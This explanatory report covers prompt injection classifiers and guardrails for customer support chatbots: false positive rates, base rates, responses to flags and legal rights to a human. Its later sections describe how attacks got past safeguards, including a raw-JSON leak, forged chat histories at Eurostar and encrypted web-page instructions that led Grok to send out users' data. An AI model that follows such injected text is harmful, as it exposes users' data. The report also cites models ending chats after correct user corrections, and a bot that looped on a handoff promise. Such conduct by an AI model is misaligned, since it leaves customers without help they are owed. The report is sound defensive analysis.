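GPT-5.2 might have done better with different instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four versions of the instructions for a language model that looks for hidden prompt injections. With one version, the model caught 11% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts. With another, it caught 93% of the attacks but flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. A shop that rewrites its classifier's instructions therefore needs to test again how many attacks the classifier misses and how many harmless messages it flags.

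### Harmless messages that look like attacks

Some classifiers learn to associate certain words with attacks and flag innocent messages that contain them. A tent's assembly guide might tell the customer to ignore the previous step if the tent has no porch, and a classifier could mistake this for an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this problem, called NotInject. The researchers found words that are much more common in prompt injections than in ordinary messages, removed unsuitable ones, and had language models write harmless sentences using the rest. The test has 339 of these sentences, divided equally among those containing one, two and three of the words. Because all the sentences are harmless, any that a classifier flags is a false positive.

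Some newer classifiers do well on this test of harmless sentences that contain suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a classifier called LLaDA-Guard, reports no false positives for that model or for Google's ShieldGemma. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. Each group has only 113 sentences, so Granite's increase represents ten more mistakes. A classifier that rarely flags anything can also easily score zero, so the test is useful only alongside a measure of the share of attacks the classifier catches.

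Unusual wording caused far more false positives in BELLS-O. Waibl and colleagues presented harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak, for example as role play or in a simple code. Specialised jailbreak detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of them, and general-purpose models flagged 14.2%. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

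These rates would be far too high for ordinary support chats, but few customers write their questions in code. Some shops might choose to block such messages even when the request is harmless. Still, the test shows that many detectors respond more to a message's form than to its purpose. They could flag a customer who playfully asks the assistant to act as a mountain guide and recommend a tent.

False positives can also occur after the customer's message has passed the check, when another classifier examines the results of tool calls. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 prompt injection detectors on 1,533 harmless tool results from simulated retail and airline support. A task counted as stopped if the detector flagged any of its results.

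| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | Support tool results flagged | Support tasks stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |

ProtectAI v2 seems to perform tolerably on ordinary text, but it would have stopped four out of five support tasks. In a separate set of simulated banking tasks, PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. In BELLS-O, however, it caught 92.1% of prompt injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

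Liu attributes such differences to training data. Detectors work best on text with the same form as their training examples, and database records look very different from chat messages. A detector that raised few false alarms in one set of simulated tasks usually raised few in the other, but its success at catching attacks was much less consistent between the two sets. A shop therefore can't choose a detector from a public ranking alone.

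Retrieved documents cause similar mistakes. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combination of defences interfered with 5.7% of legitimate retrievals. Most of these contained language that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation. Fernhill's assembly guides consist almost entirely of instructions.

### Thresholds that fail with real users

Developers often choose a threshold that flags a fixed share of harmless test messages, such as 5%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this rate holds for real users, using jailbreak detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it processes a message. The researchers set each threshold using 200 harmless instructions from a curated dataset, then applied it to real chatbot messages.

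One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless real messages, depending on the model it monitored. Real users write in more varied ways than the people who produce tidy datasets, so the detector classifies more of their messages as unusual. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real messages, false positive rates fell, but the detectors missed many attacks of certain kinds.

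Those users were talking to general chatbots, so the rate might be higher or lower for a shop's customers. Fernhill could test the classifier on its own chats before enforcing its decisions, and use the results to set the threshold.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a classifier with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags, because legitimate conversations far outnumber attacks. Suppose Fernhill's chatbot has 100,000 conversations, of which 500 are attacks, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%.

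1. It catches 95% of the 500 attacks, which is 475, and misses 25.
2. It flags 2% of the 99,500 legitimate conversations, which is 1,990.
3. It therefore flags 2,465 conversations in total, and 475 of them, about 19%, are attacks.

If Fernhill ended every flagged conversation, it would cut off about four honest customers for each attacker. In general, if *a* is the share of attacks, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then:

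precision = *aR* / (*aR* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

The answer depends heavily on *a*, as this table shows for the same classifier.

| Attacks per 100,000 conversations | Attacks flagged | Legitimate conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 19 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 500 | 475 | 1,990 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,900 | 71% |
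| 50,000 | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |

The last row resembles a test in which half the messages are attacks. A supplier could truthfully advertise 98% precision from such a test, while a shop with few attackers found that nearly all its flags were wrong.

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the classifier caught all 500 attacks, only 20% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise that share to 83%, even with recall still at 95%.

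Fernhill also needs to know whether the 2% applies to each conversation or each message. Mara's chat about her tent had five messages. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate messages, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 9.6% of legitimate five-message chats at least once. The true figure would probably be somewhat lower, because the mistakes probably aren't independent. A customer with an unusual writing style, for example, may trigger several.

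A second check on flagged conversations can remove many of the false positives. *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian* (MdKamranA) describes a system in which a fast classifier screens everything and a larger language model reviews only what it flags. If the reviewing model at Fernhill kept 95% of the correct flags and removed 90% of the wrong ones, about 451 attacks and 199 legitimate conversations would remain flagged, so 69% of the flags would be right. ServiceNow's model might remove fewer, because it is instructed to overrule the first classifier only on clear evidence of a mistake.

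### How common are attacks on support chatbots?

No company appears to have measured and published the share of its live customer service conversations that contain attacks. ServiceNow checks its false positives against real usage and describes the rate as "very low", but MdKamranA gives no figure for that rate or for the share of attacks. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent Data Privacy and Security* reports "very few successful attempts" to get past its safeguards in a year. That covers only the successes Intercom noticed, and there could have been a handful of attempts or many thousands.

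A shop can't infer the share from its number of flags alone, because a small error in the estimated false positive rate can make it impossible to tell whether there were any attacks. In the example, the classifier flagged 2,465 conversations. If its false positive rate were 2.5%, it would flag about 2,500 even with no attacks.

Fernhill's staff would have to read a random sample of conversations, including ones the classifier had not flagged. At a rate of 500 attacks per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five attacks, and could easily contain two or nine by chance. A useful estimate would require reading many thousands of conversations, which is a lot for a small shop.

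The share can also change overnight. On most days Fernhill may see almost no attacks, and nearly every flag will be a mistake. If someone posts a working trick online, as happened with Chipotle's chatbot and Meta's recovery tool, hundreds of people may try it at once. If the classifier detects the trick, most of that day's flags could be correct.

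## What happens when the chatbot ends the conversation?

Suppose Mara copies the line about ignoring the previous step from her tent's assembly guide into the chat and asks what it means, and Fernhill's classifier flags her message as an attack. Fernhill had to choose its response to flagged messages in advance, so Mara, who has done nothing wrong, gets the same response as a real attacker.

### Five responses to a flag

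The mildest response is to redirect the user by declining the request and offering something the chatbot can do. In a fixed refusal, the chatbot gives the same prepared sentence every time. A handoff passes the conversation to a human or another software agent. Conversation termination closes the chat, so further messages in it get no answer. The harshest response is to limit the account, which also affects later chats.

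| Response | What Mara sees | What the system keeps | What the mistake costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | A reply that declines and offers help with tents or orders | The whole chat, including the flagged message | A few seconds to rephrase |
| Fixed refusal | A prepared sentence | The chat, and perhaps a log entry | Several guesses at what went wrong |
| Handoff | A notice that a person will take over | The chat, which staff can read | A wait, perhaps until the next working day |
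| Closing the chat | A notice, and no box to type in | A stored record that the next chat does not use | The effort of explaining everything again |
| Limiting the account | Restrictions in every new chat | A flag on her account | Access to support, possibly for days |

Products differ in the responses they offer. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* lists three options for when a check is triggered: a fixed text, a handoff to a specific agent, or a reply that a model generates from the developer's instructions. The agent appears to be software, not a member of staff. Each type of check has its own setting, so Fernhill could send a fixed text after a suspected attack and a generated reply after an off-topic question. A generated reply can be more helpful, but if the model that writes it also processes the suspect message, the attack has another chance to work.

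Guru makes AI agents that use a company's own documents to answer questions. According to Guru's *Setting Up AI Guardrails*, when a message fails the jailbreak check, the user sees a generic error, kept vague so that attackers can't use it to refine their approach. When a message breaks a scope rule written by the company using the agent, the user sees an explanation that the company also wrote.

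Mara would get the vague error message. She would probably send the same line again and be blocked again, since the check applies to all users without exception. Fernhill wouldn't find out what happened, because administrators can't see a log of the messages Guru blocks.

ServiceNow's product keeps a log, which *Now Assist Guardian* (2025) advises companies to review for a while before they turn on blocking. Once blocking is on, users see a standard error in place of a blocked reply. A separate filter detects sensitive subjects, such as pay or workplace safety, and sends users to a menu where they can open a case or reach a live agent. If the filter has made a mistake, they can select "Proceed, not sensitive" to continue.

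ServiceNow offers this button only for sensitive subjects. It would be useless on a check for prompt injection, because attackers would press it. It might work well on an off-topic check, because an honest customer could correct the classifier in one click. Some people would press it to get free programming help, but a few answers would cost Fernhill very little.

Handoffs cost much more because they take up staff time. In the earlier example, Fernhill's classifier flagged 2,465 of 100,000 conversations, mostly by mistake. At five minutes each, those conversations would take staff about 205 hours. Most of that time would go to honest customers, many of whom would be glad to speak to a person, but a small shop might not have enough staff.

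### What closing a chat achieves

Some attackers work gradually, getting the chatbot to accept that a parcel was late, then that lateness deserves compensation, and then that a full refund is the fairest compensation. The model processes its earlier concessions along with each new message, which can make another concession more likely. Closing the chat discards this history. The attacker can paste the old conversation into a new chat, but the model then receives all of it, including the chatbot's old replies, as the user's text.

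That protection depends on where the shop stores the conversation. On the website plugins that accepted the chat history from the visitor's browser without checking it, a visitor with some technical skill could restore a chat after the chatbot had closed it. To prevent this, the shop's server has to record that the chat is over and reject any further messages in it.

Closing a conversation also caps its cost, and still saves some money if the user starts another. At the prices assumed earlier, a coding session of 60 messages costs Fernhill $3.105. If the chatbot closes each chat after 20 messages and the programmer opens two more, the three chats cost a total of about $1.31, or 58% less. The programmer would have to paste some code again, which would reduce the saving a little.

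Finally, closing the chat limits the attacker's feedback. Each refusal helps the attacker decide what to reword, and a detailed refusal helps more than a vague one. Closing the chat still gives some feedback, because the attacker can see which message came last. Fernhill would reveal less if it silently recorded the flag, withheld refunds and order details for the rest of the chat, and kept answering questions about tents.

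Starting a new chat can also help honest customers. If the classifier keeps flagging Mara's line from the assembly guide because it is still in the conversation history, a new chat helps because its history won't include that line.

### Fifty chats at 2%

An attacker who can start again gets as many attempts as they have patience for. If each chat succeeds with probability *p*, and the chats are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* chats succeeds is:

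1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an attack on Fernhill's chatbot works in 2% of chats. The probability that it fails in fifty chats in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so an attacker who tries fifty times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With only three chats, the chance is about 6%.

| Chats the attacker can start | Each succeeds 2% of the time | Each succeeds 0.1% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
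| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 9.5% |

Limiting an attacker to three chats does about as much good as allowing fifty and making the chatbot twenty times harder to fool. The limit is probably easier to achieve, if Fernhill can enforce it.

Independence between chats is a strong assumption, and it could overstate or understate how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Suppose 2% of attackers know a trick that always works and the other 98% know nothing useful. The average success rate in a first chat would still be 2%, but having fifty chats would not improve anyone's chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better in the fortieth chat than in the first. Models' replies to identical messages also vary, so sending the same text again sometimes works.

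### What a limit can follow

To hold someone to three chats, Fernhill has to recognise the person who opens the fourth.

A limit works best when it applies to an account, provided that accounts are hard to get. If anyone can register with a new email address and each account allows three chats, the attacker needs only 17 accounts to have fifty chats. Fernhill could count only accounts with a past purchase, or ask for a phone number. It could also leave product questions open to everyone and require a login before the chatbot touches an order.

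A limit on a device usually relies on a cookie or similar browser data, which the user can delete. A limit on a network address still applies after that, but the attacker can change address with a VPN, as the people who took over Instagram accounts did. Network limits can also block customers who did nothing wrong, because a university or mobile operator may put thousands of customers behind one address, and one person could use up the allowance for all of them.

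If Fernhill lets people chat anonymously, it can't reliably limit any one person. Device and network limits still make attacks slower and more tedious, which may deter someone who wants free code but won't stop a determined thief. The shop can avoid much of the problem by giving anonymous chats no access to anything worth stealing.

Fernhill could also lock Mara's order after several failed attempts to open it, regardless of who made them or from where, until she proved her identity. However, a stranger could then lock Mara out on purpose. Any of these limits must also cover email and telephone, or the attacker will switch to those.

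A less obvious problem with account limits is that mistakes are unlikely to affect all customers equally. Suppose Fernhill restricts an account after three flagged chats, and a regular customer has ten chats in a year. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of that customer's chats, independently each time, the chance of a restriction is less than one in a thousand. For a customer whose writing style triggers wrong flags in 20% of chats (an invented figure), it is about 32%. A tenfold increase in the rate of wrong flags therefore makes a restriction several hundred times as likely. A human should review the flags before a restriction takes effect.

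### Why Claude can end a chat

In 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products. Anthropic developed the feature mainly for model welfare rather than security, as part of its work on whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. The company wrote that it was highly uncertain whether they do, and described the feature as a low-cost precaution.

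Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release and reported a consistent aversion to harmful tasks, such as requests for sexual content involving children or for help with large-scale violence. It also reported "a pattern of apparent distress" when users sought such content. In simulated conversations, the model tended to end these exchanges when it could.

Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed and no hope of a productive conversation remains. Anthropic directs it not to end a chat when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never encounter the feature, even when discussing very controversial subjects.

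When Claude ends a chat, the user can't send another message in it but can start a new chat immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them. This design is reasonable for a model that might be better off out of an abusive exchange, but it would be a poor way for a shop to protect customer data, because an attacker could keep most of the conversation, change the message that got the chat ended and try again.

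A shop could still adopt the same restraint about ending conversations. For instance, a customer who writes in despair about a debt should reach a person, even if the message is abusive or far off topic.

### When models leave by themselves

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, studied when models end conversations if given the means. They tried three methods: a tool that ended the chat, a phrase the model could write to end it, and a separate question asking whether the model wanted to continue. Fish works at Anthropic, and Ensign belonged to its fellows programme.

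Researchers had three openly available models continue real conversations between the public and OpenAI's chatbots. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method it was given for leaving. These figures are probably too high. Models left more often when another model had written the earlier replies, which may have inflated the rates by up to four times. When models were asked in a separate question whether they wanted to leave, about 22% of the resulting exits were false. After allowing for both problems, the researchers estimated a real rate of 0.06% to 7%.

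That would mean anywhere from 60 to 7,000 exits per 100,000 conversations. A shop that lets its main model end conversations therefore needs to measure the rate for its own model and wording.

Some exits would be clear mistakes at a help desk. One model ended a conversation after a user correctly pointed out an error, apparently because it had come to treat its own answers as unreliable. Other exits followed messages in capital letters, mentions of mental health, or a discussion of writer's block. Models also left when users repeated a request or asked for something the model couldn't do. A customer with a real grievance may well correct the chatbot, repeat the request and type in capitals in one conversation. Ensign and colleagues did not separately test long technical support chats with frustrated users, which they acknowledge as a gap.

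Their findings on jailbreaks are more encouraging for operators. In two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, jailbreaks lowered the rate of refusals but tended to raise the rate of exits. With some jailbreaks, the model both complied and left in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% normally. This suggests an exit might sometimes catch an attack after refusal training has failed. But for two of the methods, the researchers estimated the overlap by multiplying the two rates, which can mislead if refusing and leaving are related. An exit is also little use if the model has already revealed the data.

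Microsoft's Bing chatbot, an earlier example, could end a conversation when a classifier flagged something, and it had instructions to stop responding in a confrontation. Users complained that it ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies.

They also describe less drastic designs. Auren, a chatbot for personal growth, can block a user for as long as it chooses, with longer blocks for repeated abuse and a permanent one for the worst cases. A chatbot could also keep the chat open but make replies optional, so that the model can answer again if the user calms down or changes the subject. For a shop, a ten-minute pause would slow an attacker down and make Mara wait ten minutes.

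### The customer's side

Closing suspect chats saves the operator money and staff time, gives attackers fewer attempts and reduces the risk of an embarrassing screenshot. A mistaken closure mostly harms the customer, and the operator may not notice it. In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, Brinsa (2026) warns that a customer who disappears can look like a success in the company's figures.

Distressed customers are at particular risk of being cut off by mistake, since strong emotion can look like abuse. People writing in a second language may also be at risk, because many detectors react to unusual wording. There is little good evidence on how often this happens to either group, so a shop has reason to check its own flagged chats for them. These customers may also find it hardest to work out what went wrong and rephrase.

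Better wording would help, such as "I can't continue this chat, but you can start a new one or ask for a member of staff", which gives the customer a next step without an accusation. Fernhill could add the reason when a message is flagged as off-topic, since knowing it wouldn't help someone get free code. For a suspected attack, Fernhill could reasonably keep the reason vague, as long as customers can still reach a human.

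Sometimes a chatbot offers to connect a customer to a person but never does. According to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account of $125 in 2026, and PayPal's assistant offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer. This happened four times, and she never reached anyone.

A chatbot can also close a conversation that it has just promised to hand over to a human. Arg (2025), in *Is there a way to make FIN AI not close a conversation*, reports that Intercom's support chatbot, Fin, told customers an agent would be with them soon, then asked whether they needed anything else. When they answered "No", it closed the chat. This is one operator's report, and it is unclear from the replies whether a bug or a faulty setup was the cause. Fernhill could prevent the problem by having ordinary software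 keep a case open from the moment the chatbot promises a human.

### Rules on access to a human

Legislators have begun to make that promise compulsory. Spain's Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) forbids companies from offering only automated customer service. A customer using a chatbot must be able to ask for a person at any point. Companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average, and they may not cut customers off for waiting too long. A customer who is unhappy with the person's help can ask for a supervisor.

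The law also requires companies to give customers a reference number and written proof of any complaint, and to consider the digital skills of elderly and disabled people. The burden of proof is on the company, which could find it hard to show that it had complied if its chatbot closed a chat before recording a complaint. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* gives 28 December 2026 as the deadline. The law covers basic services such as energy, transport and finance, as well as large companies, for which Kiwa lists thresholds including 250 employees and annual turnover of €50 million.

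California's law is looser. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). When a customer asks for a human during business hours, the company must make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The company must also not pass its chatbot off as a person. Violations cost up to $5,000 the first time and $10,000 after that, but only public prosecutors can enforce the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

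The definition excludes services that have a free option, so the law may not protect someone locked out of a free social media account. Fernhill is presumably too small for either law to cover.

The case for the bill rested on customers' frustration. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis for legislators, says that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". A more measured analysis for the California State Assembly acknowledges benefits but warns that an endless loop of automated replies can do particular harm in urgent matters, such as disputed transactions, debts and healthcare.

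A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the deadlines would rush human agents into errors and compromise data security. The group has an interest in cheaper rules, but its point about security is fair, because a hurried employee may skip an identity check. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called an earlier version, with a five-minute limit, too rigid. The final law's longer limit and option of an appointment partly address both objections.

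Other rules are narrower or unfinished:

- California has required food delivery platforms to provide access to a human since 1 January 2026, when automation can't solve the problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*.
- A bill in the US Congress would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer customers to a human on request, as Contact Center Pipeline (2026) reports.
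- The European Union had no general right to a human as of June 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025), though Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* points to rules on human intervention in financial services.
- Ireland's Department of Finance was putting EU rules on human assistance into effect in July 2026. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, describes them as covering shoppers, but the department's involvement suggests that they concern financial services.

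Neither Article 8 of the Spanish law, which contains the right to a human, nor California's list of exemptions makes an exception for customers whom a classifier has flagged. A large company can probably still close a chat with an attacker, since neither law requires the chatbot to keep answering. But the safest course is to put the option to ask for a human on the closing screen and keep it available to accounts that can no longer use the chatbot.

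## How do attacks get past the classifier?

Fernhill can redirect a conversation, hand it to a person or close it only after its classifier flags something. A classifier can miss an attack because someone set it up wrongly, as happened at Gap. But even a classifier that is set up correctly examines only part of what passes between the customer, the model and the shop's systems, and some attackers succeed by using the parts it doesn't examine.

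### Checking the question but not the answer

An input classifier works well if people who want something forbidden have to ask for it, but in a case that the security company Quarkslab published in November 2026, the attackers didn't have to ask. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorised attack on a client's customer support assistant. The team worked on the client's pre-production system, where the client tests software before release. They did not know which language model the assistant ran on, but its answers contained identifiers from LangChain, an open-source framework that connects models to tools, documents and other agents.

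The team made more than 200 attempts, and the first 129 failed. In all of these, they asked the assistant for information about itself. They sometimes attached the question to a legitimate one, disguised it, gave the assistant a role to play, or included forged debugging records and tool results.

The team then stopped asking about the assistant and specified the format of its answer instead. They wanted raw JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, in place of ordinary prose. The first attempt of this kind also failed, but the next one, number 131, produced a leak. By the end of the exercise the assistant had revealed:

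- the router that assigned messages, and the agents it could choose from
- its tool calls, with the arguments (the values sent to each tool)
- the output of its safety classifier
- documents from its knowledge base, including internal procedures for support staff

The chatbot never revealed its system prompt. Once the team knew which kind of request worked, a small script was enough to collect the documents subject by subject.

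El Yadini illustrates the method with a question about an insurance claim. The assistant gives a normal answer when asked for prose, but returns everything the tool sent back when asked for raw JSON. A check on the subject of the question finds nothing wrong, because the assistant is meant to answer questions about claims. The question also did not fall under the assistant's instruction to refuse questions about itself.

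The 129 failures did not show that the client's assistant was safe, though the client could easily have concluded that it was. The attempts were variations on one idea, so they gave little information about any other. The failures would put the chance of success below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence, only if every attempt had had the same independent chance.

Quarkslab built a laboratory copy of its client's system, set at an invented health insurer called MediFail Health, rather than publish the attack on the real one. The copy has a router, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier and four made-up internal procedures. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini and passes the model's output to the user unchanged. El Yadini warns that the copy is simpler than the real target and shows how the attack works, not how often it succeeds. The 129 failures and the first leak come from the real exercise, which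 involved only one assistant and so doesn't show how common the flaw is. El Yadini's summary of the leaks doesn't mention any customer records.

El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. Anthropic's results support checking the answer as well as the question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a model on a sample of prompts from people who had been trying to break its defences. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against the model's own safety training, 2% when Anthropic added an input classifier, and 0.5% when it added an output classifier too. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed. However, those prompts sought dangerous information. An internal procedure for handling refunds may look much more like a normal support answer, which could make it harder for an output classifier to catch.

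Developers can build an output check in several ways. *Output guardrails*, a design record for the UK government's GOV.UK Chat, discusses two options: asking a language model to look for several kinds of fault at once, or training a model specially for the job. The trained model could be more accurate but would need many examples and later retraining. Fernhill could use a simpler rule. Its customers never need raw JSON, so ordinary software could reject any reply in that format. This could stop many leaks like Quarkslab's, though an attacker might then get the same facts in prose.

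The model's output may also appear outside the chat window. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an assistant that identified what the user wanted, filled in a form and gave a prepared reply. The security firm extracted the system prompt by having the model write it outside the chat, although the use of prepared replies had seemed to leave little room for prompt injection. If Fernhill's assistant can add a delivery note or summarise a case for staff, the output check has to cover those texts too.

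### Checking one message at a time

A conversation can go wrong even when every message passes the classifier individually. DZone's *Stateful Guardrails Beyond Single Turn LLM Checks* gives the example of a long chat in which the fifth message looks normal and the twelfth still passes. By the twentieth something is wrong, but only comparing it with the start of the chat would reveal the problem. Payload splitting, the most successful technique in Zhang's benchmark, exploits the same weakness when the attacker spreads the pieces over several messages.

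Suppose Fernhill flags any message that scores 0.7 or more. A stranger sends five messages that lead gradually towards another customer's order, and each scores 0.3 (these scores are invented), so the classifier flags none of them. Adding up the scores would not help, because the stranger's total is 1.5, while an honest customer who sends 20 messages scoring 0.1 each reaches 2. The classifier has to examine the messages together to detect where they lead.

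Some products receive the whole conversation but check only the latest message. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for the popular website system Drupal, describes two such checks. One looks for fixed patterns of text, and the other keeps a chatbot on topic.

If the classifier checks only the latest message, an attack can get through even though every message is checked when the user sends it. When a blocked message stays in the history, the model still processes it along with the next message, so the user can send a short follow-up that is innocent by itself and passes the check. Guernier's support chatbot had the opposite problem, because its check re-examined old messages and could keep flagging a customer for one early mistake. Deleting a blocked message from the history would prevent both problems, but it would not help with a request split across several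 messages, since no single piece gets blocked.

### Eurostar's unchecked history

The chatbot on the train company Eurostar's website had a more serious version of this flaw. Ross Donald, of the security company Pen Test Partners, found it while using the site and published the details on 22 December 2025. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his report at length.

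Eurostar's chat window ran in the visitor's browser. Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) explains that the window sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server every time, because the model does not store earlier messages. The server checked the content of messages and gave each one that passed a cryptographic signature, a code that proves the server has approved that text.

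The server verified the signature only on the latest message. An attacker could send a harmless message, get it approved, and change the earlier messages in the browser before the conversation went back to the server. The altered messages reached the model unchecked. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because the classifier never received the hostile text.

Donald used this to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. Two other weaknesses came to light:

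- The page displayed the chatbot's replies as HTML without making any code in them harmless, as Lenovo's did. Donald showed this only in his own browser.
- The server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages. If it also stored and replayed chats under them, an attacker might have been able to put code into another visitor's chat, but Donald did not test this.

No other users' data leaked in the test. A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM that "no sensitive customer data was at risk", because the chatbot had no access to other systems and a customer login protected all data. Donald's findings are consistent with this. City AM's headline, *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, is harder to justify, though a customer could have been exposed if the untested attack on other visitors' chats had worked.

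mldangelo, in *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, goes further and argues that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities at all. mldangelo works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models. On this view, getting past a guardrail matters only if the guardrail was protecting something, and a public help chatbot with no tools had nothing to protect. The system prompt was no great loss either, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. mldangelo accepts that the HTML flaw needed fixing, and Donald also wrote that the problems were not desperately serious.

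This is a convincing assessment of the damage to Eurostar. But if a company had later given the same chatbot access to bookings, it would have been relying on a check that any technically skilled visitor could avoid. Donald was mainly concerned about what would happen after such a change.

Eurostar was slow to respond to the report. Donald first wrote to the company on 11 June 2025 and got no answer. A colleague reached its head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar had outsourced its system for receiving such reports and had no record of Donald's. At one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

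Verifying the signature on every message would have helped, but a visitor could still have deleted approved messages, changed their order or copied some from another chat. A single signature covering the entire conversation in order would prevent that. A simpler fix is for the server to store the history itself and accept only the new message from the browser. *Trusted message history*, part of the documentation for the AI agent toolkit Strands Agents, gives the same advice.

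That documentation also describes a greater danger. In the toolkit's Python version, an agent that receives a history ending in a tool call runs the tool without using the model. Whoever wrote that part of the history chooses the tool and its arguments. If Fernhill built its assistant this way and accepted the history from the browser, a stranger could request an order record without having to jailbreak the model. Kaya and colleagues found forgeable histories on thousands of websites, so Eurostar's mistake is not unusual.

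### Text that arrives by another route

A classifier on the chat window doesn't check web pages, product reviews or emails unless the developer sends those through it too. Even then, it may check them in a different form from the one the model eventually uses.

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, by Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa. Utevsky put encrypted instructions on a web page, along with the means to decrypt them. Guardrails typically scan text without decrypting it, so the instructions passed as meaningless characters. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. xAI had known about the attack since June, but it still worked when Ars Technica reported it in August.

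Grok is a general assistant that opens pages from anywhere on the web. Fernhill's chatbot needs only the shop's own documents, so an attacker has fewer places to hide instructions. But customers write the product reviews, so an attacker could hide instructions there. A model capable enough to explain a warranty may also be able to decode text that the classifier can't.

Information can also enter by one route and leave by another. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how De Ceukelaire, in tests, attacked a common feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. De Ceukelaire forged a sender address so that a chatbot treated a request as coming from a genuine customer. Combined with an instruction typed into the chat, this made the company send a phishing email, a fraudulent message designed to deceive its recipient, from its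 own support address. The recipient took no part in the chat and had good reason to trust the sender. A check on the chat might have caught the typed instruction, but it could not have detected the forged address.

### Requests that look ordinary

Some attacks contain nothing unusual in any message, reply or document. The Instagram attackers made plain requests, and only checking the account records could have shown that the accounts belonged to someone else.

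Polite argument sometimes works too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured how often a single persuasive message got a harmful answer, without feedback or retries. An attempt succeeded if at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. The success rate was 0.42% for Claude Fable 5, 3.00% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% for Claude Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, one persuasive message did almost as well as an automated search through many versions of a request.

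The requests in the study were for seriously harmful material, such as help with cybercrime, so the results can't show how often a customer would persuade a chatbot to give an undeserved refund.

### Attackers who adapt

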